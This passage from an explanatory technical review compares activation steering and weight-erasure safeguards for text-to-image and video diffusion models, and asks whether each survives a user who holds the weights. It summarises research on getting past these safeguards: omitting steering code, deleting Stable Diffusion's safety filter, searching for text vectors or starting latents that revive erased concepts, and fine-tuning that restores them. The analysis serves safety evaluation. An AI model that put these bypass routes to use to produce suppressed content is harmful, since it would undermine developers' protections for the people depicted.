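Finding the vectors can take little compute. SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL, produces an image in one step, so it yields one vector per layer. Gaintseva and colleagues found that those vectors also worked at every step of the full SDXL model.

They steered every cross-attention layer. Research on music generators suggests that steering fewer layers may be enough, at least for some models. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) found that a small group of neighbouring cross-attention layers controlled vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genre. Steering only those layers changed the chosen attribute with less damage to the rest of the piece. They note that studies of image generators found different layers responsible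 for different kinds of concept, so an operator steering several concepts may need to steer several groups of layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

With difference-of-means vectors, the developer names a concept first and then looks for its direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without concept labels. Many of these features match something a person would recognise. The network rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present and keeps only the strongest few, and its decoder adds those up to rebuild the vector.

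In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a block that mainly affects style and the other at a block that mainly affects objects. They generated pictures from 81,600 prompts and recorded the blocks' activations over 50 steps. Each block produces 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers per step for each picture, so storing them all would take about 2.7 terabytes per block.

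The features for a concept were chosen by a score, which was each feature's share of the total activation on pictures with the concept minus its share on pictures without it. Very few features scored highly, and an object needed only about two on average.

SAeUron removes a concept by making the activations of its features negative. At each patch, if a selected feature is more active than its average over a validation set, the sampler multiplies its activation by the feature's average on pictures of the concept and by a negative number, the steering strength. With a strength of −1 and an average of 2 on those pictures, an activation of 3 becomes −6. The decoder then subtracts the feature's direction instead of adding it. The sampler also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that information outside the dictionary isn't lost.

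Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. The score averages how often the removed concept disappears, how well other concepts of the same kind survive, and how well concepts of the other kind survive. SAeUron scored 97.85% for styles, the best of the ten methods compared, and 83.69% for objects, behind a fine-tuning method at 94.28%. It increased generation time by about 10%. It did less well on concepts missing from its autoencoder's training data, so an operator who wants to block something new may have to train another autoencoder.

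Prompted by the weaker results on objects, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) compared activations with and without this kind of steering in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They found that steering spread the activations over a wider range than the denoiser normally produces. When they removed horses, strong steering left visible flaws in the picture, while weak steering left parts of the horse. The features still located the object well.

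Cassano and colleagues therefore kept the autoencoder only as a detector. When a feature for the unwanted object is active in a patch, their method replaces the patch's whole activation vector with one copied from a randomly chosen object-free patch of the same picture. The denoiser has just produced each copied vector, so none falls outside its usual range. If the object fills the picture, no object-free patch exists, and the method uses random noise instead.

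This raised the average on UnlearnCanvas to as much as 95.33%, which is 3.82% better than the best earlier autoencoder method for objects. It also removed the need to search for a suitable strength for each concept. However, the operator can no longer adjust the strength, because each patch is either replaced or left alone. They can only widen the area around the detected object.

### Steering video generators

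The basic operation is the same for video models, though they involve more data. *Pulling The REINS* (Kundu, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) steers with a single vector that represents safety in general. The developer generates videos from prompts likely to give unsafe results, and a classifier labels each video safe or unsafe. For every layer of the denoiser, the developer averages the activations from the early steps and uses supervised principal component analysis to find the direction that depends most on the labels.

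With only two labels, REINS finds the same direction as a difference of means. It takes the leading eigenvector of a matrix that, for two labels, is a multiple of ddᵀ, where d is the average activation for safe videos minus the average for unsafe ones. That eigenvector points along d. REINS therefore differs from CASteer mainly in that the developer sorts the examples by what the finished videos show rather than by what the prompts contain.

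During generation, REINS adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer, at every position in the video, usually over the first half of the steps. It does so in both runs of the denoiser that classifier-free guidance uses. The sampler then rescales each channel of the activations to its previous size, because the addition alone caused colour shifts and oversaturation. CASteer's reflection also keeps vectors at a normal size.

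Kundu and colleagues found that steering worked best about halfway through the network, even though deeper layers separated safe from unsafe videos more clearly. After a change near the end, too few layers remain to carry it into the video. The researchers tried several layers and kept the one that gave the highest share of safe videos, as long as visual and motion quality stayed close to the original.

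REINS was tested on nine text-to-video and image-to-video models with between 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Unlike CASteer, it doesn't check whether a concept is present before acting. It applies the same steering to every request, so harmless videos change too, and the limits on quality loss are the main protection against excessive changes.

### What must be present at generation

Each method needs its own files and code beside the model's checkpoint.

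| Method | Extra files | Extra code |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | A list of phrases | Token selection and projection before sampling; switching embeddings and rescaling features during it |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | A detector such as NudeNet, or CLIP with a few phrases | Scoring the estimated picture and computing gradients back to the text embedding |
| CASteer | Steering vectors for each cross-attention layer | A projection after each of those layers |
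| SAeUron | Autoencoder weights (0.2 GB), a list of features and their average activations | Encoding, changing and decoding the activations after one block |
| Patch replacement (Cassano and colleagues) | The same kinds of file as SAeUron | Detecting and replacing patches after one block |
| REINS | One vector, a layer number and a strength | Adding the vector and rescaling at that layer |

The developer can keep the calibration material, because it isn't needed once the vectors or autoencoders exist. This material includes CASteer's prompt pairs, the activations that trained SAeUron's autoencoders, and the classifier that labelled videos for REINS. Safe Text Embedding Guidance is the exception, because its detector must run alongside the image model whenever the safeguard is in use.

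## What does it take to switch steering off?

A person who runs an image generator on their own machine can leave steering out. The argument that steering therefore does not protect against such a person has four premises:

1. A steering method leaves the weights as they were.
2. The method consists of code, sometimes with a few extra files, that runs alongside the denoiser.
3. Whoever runs the sampler decides which code it contains.
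4. Leaving out the steering code takes no training, no special skill and no extra computing.

It follows that steering cannot restrict someone who has the weights and runs the sampler.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument. It grouped Safe Latent Diffusion with image filters, as methods that are quick to deploy but that a user with access to the parameters can easily get around. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the point about newer methods, including SAFREE, TraSCE and SAeUron, which it calls "external, removable modules". It says that an adversary who downloads a published checkpoint can query the model without them.

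Both teams were proposing weight erasure as the alternative, so they had a reason to stress this weakness. But designers of steering methods also accept the first premise. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) introduces a new steering method and presents its ability to work "without modifying the base model" as an advantage.

The fourth premise understates the case, because leaving steering out saves computing. Xiahou and colleagues timed three methods on SDXL-Turbo, which took 0.68 seconds per picture. SAFREE added 14.4% to that time, SAeUron 73.3% and TraSCE 125.8%. A user who omits TraSCE therefore gets pictures in less than half the time. (The overhead depends heavily on the model: SAeUron's designers measured only about 10% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.)

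Leaving steering out also takes no skill, because an ordinary pipeline doesn't include it. Anyone who loads an open checkpoint into one gets unsteered images.

### The released weights keep the concept

Steering also gives the developer a reason to leave the unwanted ability in the model, because safety guidance works only if the denoiser has learned the concept. Schramowski and colleagues advise keeping some objectionable images in the training data. A developer who does so and then publishes the checkpoint has released a model that can make the unwanted pictures, along with separate code that steers the model away from them.

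*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between avoiding a concept, which can leave the model's knowledge intact, and destroying that knowledge. The paper makes this distinction for weight erasure, but steering is a form of avoidance because it doesn't change the model.

Schramowski and colleagues assumed that a model without this knowledge would be harder to steer, but did not train one to test this. Their results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggest that partial removal weakens steering only a little. Its developer had filtered sexual images out of the training data, yet for sexual prompts the Max preset still cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 29% to 5%. The filtering had left enough of this knowledge for the guidance to use. Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 pictures with exposed body parts from this model, compared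 with 796 from version 1.4 on the same prompts.

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives better evidence that steering depends on retained knowledge. Shin, Na and colleagues added steering to four versions of a model whose weights had been trained to avoid nudity, using a method called DUO, and then tried Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced no detectable nudity.

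| Strength of the weight change | DUO alone | With safety guidance | With SAFREE | With safety guidance and a recovered embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90 | 95 | 94 | 100 |
| Second | 93 | 94 | 84 | 98 |
| Third | 72 | 72 | 68 | 99 |
| Weakest | 44 | 48 | 57 | 94 |

Ordinary safety guidance added at most five points, and SAFREE made two of the four versions worse. Shin and colleagues explain that the altered model no longer responds to phrases such as "Sexual Acts", so steering away from them has little effect. This explanation fits safety guidance well but SAFREE less well, because SAFREE computes its projection from the text embedding before the denoiser runs.

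For the last column, they searched for a text vector that made the altered model produce nude pictures again, and used that vector as the unsafe description. Steering worked again, although the pictures differed more from the original model's. The search succeeded only because the altered weights still contained the concept under a different description.

Results for violence varied more. On the weakest version, safety guidance raised the success rate from 19% to 58%, probably because that model still responded to the words. On the strongest version, it lowered the rate from 61% to 56%.

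Energy steering uses an outside judge, so it does not need the denoiser to respond to the concept's name. In principle, a developer could therefore weaken the concept in the weights and still use energy steering.

Someone who knows how to steer a generator can also reverse the steering. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing the guidance direction could produce a generator of mainly inappropriate content. They report no experiment testing this, and reversal probably adds little for content that a user can already request in a prompt.

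It could matter more for activation steering, where the developer has already located a concept inside the network. Xiahou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to suppress a nudity feature in one example and to strengthen a cartoon-style feature in another. Someone could likewise use a published direction for a harmful concept to suppress or strengthen that concept.

### Stable Diffusion's image filter

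Users had also disabled an earlier safeguard, the filter in the first public version of Stable Diffusion that replaced flagged pictures with a black image. Gandikota and colleagues note that the filter was easy to disable because the code and weights were both public. They cite a tutorial from August 2022 in which a user promised, in the title, to remove it in five seconds.

Many users had ordinary reasons for wanting the filter removed. In *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, people reported that it had blocked pictures of fractals, the sun wearing sunglasses and an astronaut riding a horse, which was the model's own example prompt. Contributors said that removing it took a line or two of code. One declined to give details, out of respect for the developers' choice to include a safety feature.

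The Stable Diffusion safety filter was obfuscated and poorly documented, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They found that it checked for sexual content but not for violence or gore. They argued that future safety measures should be open and documented so that others could improve them. Openness would help honest developers fix such gaps, but it would not stop a user from deleting the filter.

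Companies could drop the filter as easily as individuals could. Schramowski and colleagues tested Lexica, a website that had recently added image generation with Stable Diffusion, using examples they knew the filter would withhold. The site generated the pictures, apparently without any restriction.

The filter is an imperfect parallel for steering. When the filter raises a false alarm, the user loses the whole picture, whereas unnecessary steering usually just alters it, so users have less reason to object to steering. But the filter, unlike steering, ran by default in Hugging Face's library, so users had to act to avoid it.

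### Who can leave it out in each arrangement

In the developer's own service, only the developer can switch steering off. Users can weaken it only if the developer offers a setting for it.

When another company hosts the model, that company decides whether to use steering. The developer can require steering in the licence, but cannot see which code the host runs. Lexica was in this position with the image filter. If the model is open-weight, users can also move to a host that doesn't use steering.

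The maker of a closed app on the user's device keeps control of steering only while the user cannot alter the program or extract the weights. App makers often protect weights poorly. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's systems and found that 368 exposed their trained parameters in plain form. It also reports that editing 16 bytes of one weight file on a test device changed a model's prediction for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth.

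*NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a survey by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models. Among apps that did, 66% of the models could still be extracted. If both figures apply to the same set of apps, roughly 80% were exposed. These surveys cover on-device models in general, and Apple's exposed weight files averaged little more than a megabyte. They show how app makers commonly treat weights, but they don't establish how well a commercial image generator would be protected.

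In a local pipeline, the user decides.

### Can hardware enforce the sampling code?

The third premise, that whoever runs the sampler chooses its code, could fail if the weights worked only inside an approved program. Encrypting the checkpoint is not enough to ensure this, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out that in ordinary operation the weights sit unencrypted in the machine's memory. Anyone with enough control over the machine, such as the user of a personal computer, can read them there.

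*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes schemes that lock a model by altering a small set of sensitive parameters, which makes it useless until a key restores the original values. A user with the key has the complete original model, including anything steering was supposed to suppress.

*PCDiff* (Gai, 2025) adds authentication layers to an image generator's decoder, so that users without valid credentials get deliberately degraded pictures. This controls who can generate good pictures but doesn't limit what an authorised user generates. Work by Bui and colleagues, described in *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026), comes closer to controlling content. It uses learned prompts to suppress chosen concepts and a secret key to restore them. Both designs depend on keys, and neither forces the user to run a particular sampler.

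A trusted execution environment offers stronger control. It is an area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. To enforce steering with it, a developer would:

1. distribute the weights in encrypted form;
2. have the user's processor prove that it is running the approved program, unmodified;
3. release the decryption key only to that program;
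4. let the program run the sampler, with steering included, and return only the finished picture.

*OML* (2024) proposes a similar system for models that people download. The program in the protected area checks a permission code for each input before running the model. The proposal requires a guarantee that a malicious user cannot modify the program or retrieve its intermediate results.

Slow speed has been the main obstacle on users' devices. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) reported that operations in these environments typically ran orders of magnitude slower than outside them. Memory is also limited, so most methods load a model in pieces or protect only some of its layers, according to *Amulet* (2025). Stable Diffusion's denoiser alone takes up about 1.7 GB at two bytes per parameter.

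A common compromise keeps the sensitive operations in the protected area and sends the heavy matrix multiplications to the graphics processor, with the weights disguised. The device's owner can observe everything on that processor, so the protection depends on the disguise. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke one such scheme, ArrowCloak, built for language models. An owner who recovers the weights even once can run them with any sampler, including one without steering.

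Newer server hardware protects the graphics processor as well. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted on the processors and on the links between them, so the machine's operator can run a program but can't read or alter it. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), confidential computing made two language models produce 17.7% and 21.1% fewer tokens per second. The Blackwell study found that software and configuration changes could remove most of the slowdown.

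This technology suits models hosted by another company. A developer could supply encrypted weights that run only with an approved sampler, so the host could not remove the steering. However, both benchmarks used language models, and neither tested an image generator with steering. The idea is less mature for users' own devices. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) still describes using trusted hardware to tie licensed weights to one device as novel, to its authors' knowledge.

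Even a perfect version would not protect an open-weight release, because a checkpoint that runs only inside an approved program is a closed app and no longer open-weight. It would also do nothing about checkpoints people have already downloaded in readable form.

### Do defaults still matter?

A defender of steering can reply that most users are not adversaries. Many never change the default settings, and some get disturbing pictures they did not ask for. Steering that is on by default helps these users even if anyone could remove it.

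Accidental explicit output is a problem. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the word "body" preceded by a nationality or country name, for 50 countries. A detector found explicit nudity in 35% of the pictures on average, and in more than 75% of those for "japanese body". They traced the difference to the training data, where a search for the same phrase returned mostly explicit images. With safety guidance at the Strong preset, the average fell to about 9% and the Japanese figure to 12%. That setting would have helped people who used such a prompt to find an anatomy chart, even if they didn't know it existed.

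Safe Latent Diffusion works better as a user-controlled setting than as a means of enforcement. Its adjustable list of unwanted concepts follows Stable Diffusion's policy of giving users control. Its designers also expected users' needs to differ, since an adult artist may accept nudity in an oil painting that would be unsuitable for a child.

A default safeguard helps only if people keep it on, and none of these studies measured how many do. False alarms on harmless pictures gave people a reason to remove the image filter. Users may be more likely to keep safety guidance, since about 63% of judgements in a user study by Schramowski and colleagues rated the steered picture at least as good as the original. But safety guidance takes extra computing time, which gives users on slower machines a reason to turn it off.

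In a local pipeline, the developer of the program the user installs also has to make steering the default. Hugging Face offered Safe Latent Diffusion as a separate pipeline, so people who loaded the standard one did not get its protection.

The reply is a good reason to include steering in popular image programs, since the more users keep the default, the more accidental nudity it prevents. But it does not answer the objection, which concerns people who want the forbidden picture. One user who leaves out the steering code can make as many sexual images of a real person as they like, however many others keep it.

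## Does writing the same change into the weights protect a released model better?

Weight erasure puts the safeguard in the checkpoint instead of the sampling code, so an adversary can no longer remove it by leaving out code. In some versions, the developer performs the same calculation as in steering, but only once, before release. But the second adversary can also search for unusual inputs or train the model further, and researchers have tested both attacks since 2023.

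### Training a model to imitate its own steered predictions

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns guidance into a training target. Its aim resembles that of energy steering: to divide each image's probability by the probability that the image shows the concept, raised to a power η. This power is the erasure strength. Rewritten as a noise prediction, the aim becomes

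target = ε(z, ∅) − η × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here ε is the frozen original denoiser, and c is the text embedding of the unwanted concept. The formula is classifier-free guidance with a scale of −η, so it exaggerates the prompt's effect in the opposite direction.

A steering method would compute this at every step of every picture. ESD instead trains a copy of the denoiser, ε′, to produce the target by itself when it receives c. The training minimises

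‖ε′(z, c) − target‖²

In the earlier example of classifier-free guidance, the denoiser predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. If that prompt names the concept, the copy's training target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 at a strength of 1, and 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1 at a strength of 3. Suppose the copy learns to predict 0.1 with the prompt and still predicts 0.2 without it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler then computes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95. The ordinary guidance formula now moves the picture away from the concept, without a safety term or a third run of the denoiser.

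The training needs the concept's name but no pictures. For each update, the copy produces an unfinished image of the concept, and the frozen original predicts the noise in it with and without the name. Gandikota and colleagues made 1,000 updates, each on one image. By comparison, they say, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU hours.

The effect of erasure depends on which weights are trained. Training only the cross-attention layers ties the erasure to the words of the prompt. This suits erasing a style by the artist's name, because other styles hardly change. Training the other layers removes the concept even when the prompt does not mention it, which suits erasing nudity. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style by training the other layers, paintings in other artists' styles changed too.

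### Folding a projection into a layer

Embedding projection can move into the weights without any training. At full strength it turns an embedding e into e − (e·u)u, where u is the concept's direction. The same operation in matrix form is (I − uuᵀ)e, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the multiplication can be regrouped:

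W[(I − uuᵀ)e] = [W(I − uuᵀ)]e

On the left, the sampler changes the embedding and leaves the layer unchanged. On the right, the developer stores W(I − uuᵀ) in the checkpoint, and the sampler runs as usual.

Take the earlier vectors u = (0.6, 0.8) and e = (1, 2), and a layer W = (2, 1) that produces a single number. Without any safeguard the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The two routes then run as follows:

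- **Steering:** the projection gives e′ = (−0.32, 0.24), and the layer outputs 2 × (−0.32) + 1 × 0.24 = −0.40.
- **Editing:** W·u is 2, so the edited layer is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its output for the original e is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.40.

In Stable Diffusion, text enters the denoiser through the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. A weight edit that matches steering exactly must therefore change all of these matrices, of which there are 32 in a denoiser with 16 such layers.

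The edit deletes the layer's component along u only at full strength, which is exactly 1. The layer's response to u is then 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so two embeddings that differ only along u produce the same output. At half strength, the edited layer is (1.4, 0.2) and its response to u falls from 2 to 1, so an embedding with more of the concept can compensate. A strength of 2, which CASteer uses, reverses the sign of the response but keeps its full size.

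Closed-form erasure methods, which compute new weights directly instead of training them, are close relatives of this edit. Kim and Qi give their general form as choosing W to minimise

‖W c_erase − W₀ c_target‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix, c_erase the embedding of the unwanted phrase and c_target that of a replacement, such as "artist" for "Van Gogh". For a single phrase, many matrices bring this to zero. The one closest to W₀ is the projection edit plus a term that gives the unwanted phrase the replacement's output. If the replacement is a vector of zeros, only the projection remains. Practical methods add further terms to protect other concepts.

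The regrouping works only when the same matrix multiplies every input at every step, and several steering methods do not meet that condition. SAFREE picks tokens and a number of steps for each prompt. CASteer's clipping checks the sign of a dot product at each patch, and its vectors can differ between steps. Safety guidance combines several runs of the denoiser, and the methods that use an outside judge depend on the picture. Training can imitate some of this, because the denoiser receives the prompt and the step number, but the operator can no longer adjust the result for each request.

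### Training suppression into the weights with sparse features

Until recently, researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders to steer models during generation, as in SAeUron. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one as a training aid.

PEAK trains an autoencoder on the denoiser's activations and then freezes it. To find the features for a concept, it compares matched prompts with and without that concept. Each feature's score is its average activation multiplied by the share of steps at which it ranks among the strongest. PEAK selects the features that score highly on the prompts with the concept but not on those without it. These features are fairly specific. Switching off three of them cut detections of exposed breasts from 283 to 7, although detections of bellies also fell, from 132 to 52.

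A copy of the denoiser then trains on unfinished images from the original model, with the loss

mean of a² over the concept's features + 0.02 × mean of (a − a₀)² over all other features

where a is the copy's activation and a₀ the original's. The first part pushes the concept's features towards zero, and the second keeps everything else near its old value. Without the second part, image quality collapsed. When training ends, the developer can discard the autoencoder, since the finished checkpoint runs in an ordinary pipeline.

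On the 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, NudeNet detected 582 exposed body parts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 15 with the steering method TraSCE, and 6 with PEAK. PEAK also changed harmless pictures less, with an FID of 41.59 compared with 69.53 for TraSCE (lower is closer). Jiang and colleagues use "persistent" to mean that hostile prompts rarely bring the concept back. The average success rate of three such attacks dropped from 96.52% to 5.63%. Those attacks don't measure whether the concept stays removed after further training.

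### What ESD achieved, and what it cost

ESD's own results date from 2023 and come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they matter now mainly as the start of this line of work. On the same 4,703 prompts, the original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts, Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417, and ESD at a strength of 1 produced 134. Jiang and colleagues later measured ESD again, counting detected body parts instead of images, and found a similar reduction, from 582 to 70.

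Gandikota and colleagues also varied the strength and checked how well a classifier recognised pictures of ten ordinary objects.

| Erasure strength | Nudity erased | Loss of object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 3 to 10 reduced nudity by another four points and accuracy by another twenty. A host who steers can lower the strength for a harmless request, but with an edited checkpoint every user gets the lower accuracy on every picture.

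Editing the weights with ESD suppressed an artist's style better than steering did. In one study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Imitations from the original Stable Diffusion scored 3.21. The score fell to 1.12 with ESD, 2.00 with safety guidance and 2.22 with a negative prompt.

Whole objects were harder to remove. When Gandikota and colleagues removed ten object classes one at a time, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the removed class and to 63.2% for the other nine. Accuracy for churches was still 54.2% after their removal, because the edit took away the crosses but left the buildings.

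Erasing a concept harms some of a model's other concepts more than others. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased concepts one at a time and measured how well the model could still produce 25 kinds of object. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, damaged pictures of other dogs but had little effect on most vehicles and instruments. Bell cotes and oboes, which the model drew poorly to begin with, got worse whichever concept the researchers erased.

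The replacement concept also made a difference. Replacing "English springer" with an empty prompt did more harm than replacing it with "Clumber spaniel", a similar breed. A synonym did the least harm but failed to erase the dog. Choosing a suitable related concept by hand is impractical for each entry in a long list of concepts to erase, so Bui and colleagues built a method that searches for one automatically.

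### Is the concept still in the edited model?

The abstract of ESD's paper states that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights." Elsewhere, the paper says only that users cannot *easily* circumvent erasure. The stronger claim is right that deleting code does not undo the edit, but it also rules out every other way of circumventing it.

Within months, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested five methods that change the weights, including ESD, and two steering methods, the negative prompt and safety guidance. Without changing any model's weights, they searched for text vectors that would bring the erased concept back, and this worked against all seven methods. For ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 9.9% of pictures after erasure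 and 57.9% after the search. For ESD the figures were 0.2% and 60.1%. The results for two film actors were similar, and for nudity the average count of exposed body parts was higher after the search than in the original model.

Pham and colleagues tested whether the search found concepts that were still in the models or added new ones. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without a particular digit. The search worked much less well for the missing digit, which suggests that the erased concepts were still in the larger models.

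Safety guidance was the hardest of the seven to defeat, especially at its Max preset. But the attackers in this study had agreed to leave the safety term running, which a person with the weights has no reason to do, so the result doesn't show that steering protects a released model better than editing. The attack on safety guidance also became more effective with more graphics memory, so part of the difficulty was computational.

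In 2025 Lu and colleagues, who include several of the people behind ESD and this critique, compared edited models on ten objects and three art styles, using several independent tests. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target concept or, in the last column, unrelated concepts. Besides ESD, it covers UCE, a closed-form edit of the cross-attention layers; STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them; and gradient ascent, which directly lowers the likelihood of the concept's images.

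| Method | Concept requested by name | After a search for text vectors | Completing an image the original model began | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

For the third column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest, which shows how much each edited model can still draw. UCE's could finish most of the pictures, although all five methods appear to work if judged by the first column alone. This is a diagnostic test rather than a realistic attack, because someone who has the original model does not need the edited one.

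This fits the algebra of the projection edit. Deleting a direction from the cross-attention matrices stops the corresponding phrase from influencing the image. The layers that form shapes and textures keep their weights, so even if the deletion is complete, another input can still produce the same content.

Lu and colleagues classify UCE and ESD as avoidance and place gradient ascent closer to destruction. The two methods that best resisted the search also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, with accuracy of about 52% compared with 70% to 75% for the others (last column). Even with these two methods, adding random noise during generation sometimes brought back a concept that the optimised searches had missed.

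The search for text vectors changes one input to the denoiser. A person running a local pipeline also controls another, the random latent from which the picture starts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, found that a well-chosen starting latent could bring back erased concepts in all eight erasure methods they examined, again with the weights fixed. Their own erasure method, CeFlune, had the lowest average attack success rate of the methods they compared under five attacks. All five attacks changed the inputs and left the weights fixed.

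### What happens when someone trains the model further

Pham and colleagues excluded further training from their tests because they considered it trivial that a model trained on enough pictures of a concept would produce it again. Later work suggests that training on pictures that do not show the concept can also bring it back.

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on other subjects of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities from a model, they trained it on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows the percentage of pictures that contained the erased content before and after fine-tuning, for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

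| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects almost vanished, although nobody in this experiment was trying to undo it. An ordinary user who adapts a "safe" model to a new purpose could therefore bring back the unwanted content without noticing. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that some edited models produced an erased object when the prompt named something else, such as a car when asked for an aeroplane.

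The single edited layer from the projection example helps explain this. A training update changes such a layer in proportion to its inputs. The layer's response to u stays at zero if no training prompt has a component along u, but each update restores some of that response if the prompts overlap with u. Prompts about celebrities are likely to overlap with one another. Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same condition in a simplified linear model, where some of the concept inevitably returned whenever the new training overlapped even slightly with the erased directions.

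UCE's results barely changed in this test, but that does not mean it had removed the concepts. Unsafe content was already at 65% before the test began. For objects and famous faces, the searches by Pham and by Lu had recovered much of what UCE erased. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) aimed deliberately simple fine-tuning at concepts that UCE and ESD had erased, and the concepts often returned with high visual quality with very little computing. One of their two techniques was DreamBooth, which people ordinarily use to teach a model a new subject, such as their own dog, from a small set of pictures. Liu and Zhang call the conflict between personalisation and erasure a potential paradox, because the tools that make a model adaptable can also restore what its developer took out.

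### Making an edit resist further training

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that models from erasure methods designed to withstand hostile prompts still relearned the erased concepts when someone fine-tuned them for that purpose. The paper aimed to prevent this relearning. Kim and Qi describe an earlier attempt, IMMA, as changing the weights in advance so that later unauthorised adaptation works poorly.

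*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) demonstrated a relearning attack that reversed leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning, then introduced a method called DiMUM to resist it. DiMUM held up better against that attack and preserved image quality well. But the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and DiMUM may do little against a real adversary who uses different training data, trains for longer or changes the learning rate.

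Even if an edit destroyed a concept completely, a user with suitable pictures could try to teach it again, because techniques such as DreamBooth can teach a model a subject it has never seen. The user would lose only the head start that leftover knowledge gives. A developer could try to prevent this by making the whole model hard to fine-tune, but many people download open weights to adapt them. The edit therefore has to block relearning of the concept without blocking other fine-tuning, and the results with related celebrities suggest that the two can overlap closely.

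Weight erasure therefore protects a released model better than steering does. It keeps working when a user changes samplers or forgets to install anything, and it reduces accidental nudity for everyone who uses the unmodified file. Undoing it takes a search or a training run, some example pictures and a suitable graphics processor, whereas undoing steering takes none of these. That will stop people with little skill or patience, but it will only delay a determined person, who can then publish the restored weights for everyone else.

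### When the unedited checkpoint is already public

All of these tests start from the edited file, but a user rarely has to. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4, on which most of the experiments ran, has been available for download since 2022. Anyone who wants the erased concept can use that version without any search or training. An edited copy of a public model therefore protects only the people who choose to use that copy.

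Publishing both the original and the edited weights can reveal which concepts were erased, including the names of private individuals who asked for removal, which a developer may prefer not to disclose. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) identified erased concepts by comparing the two sets of weights.

The edit can restrict users only if the developer makes it before the first release and keeps the unedited weights private. Withdrawing an older checkpoint later does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

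## What does a hosted service gain from setting the strength per request, and what does it cost?

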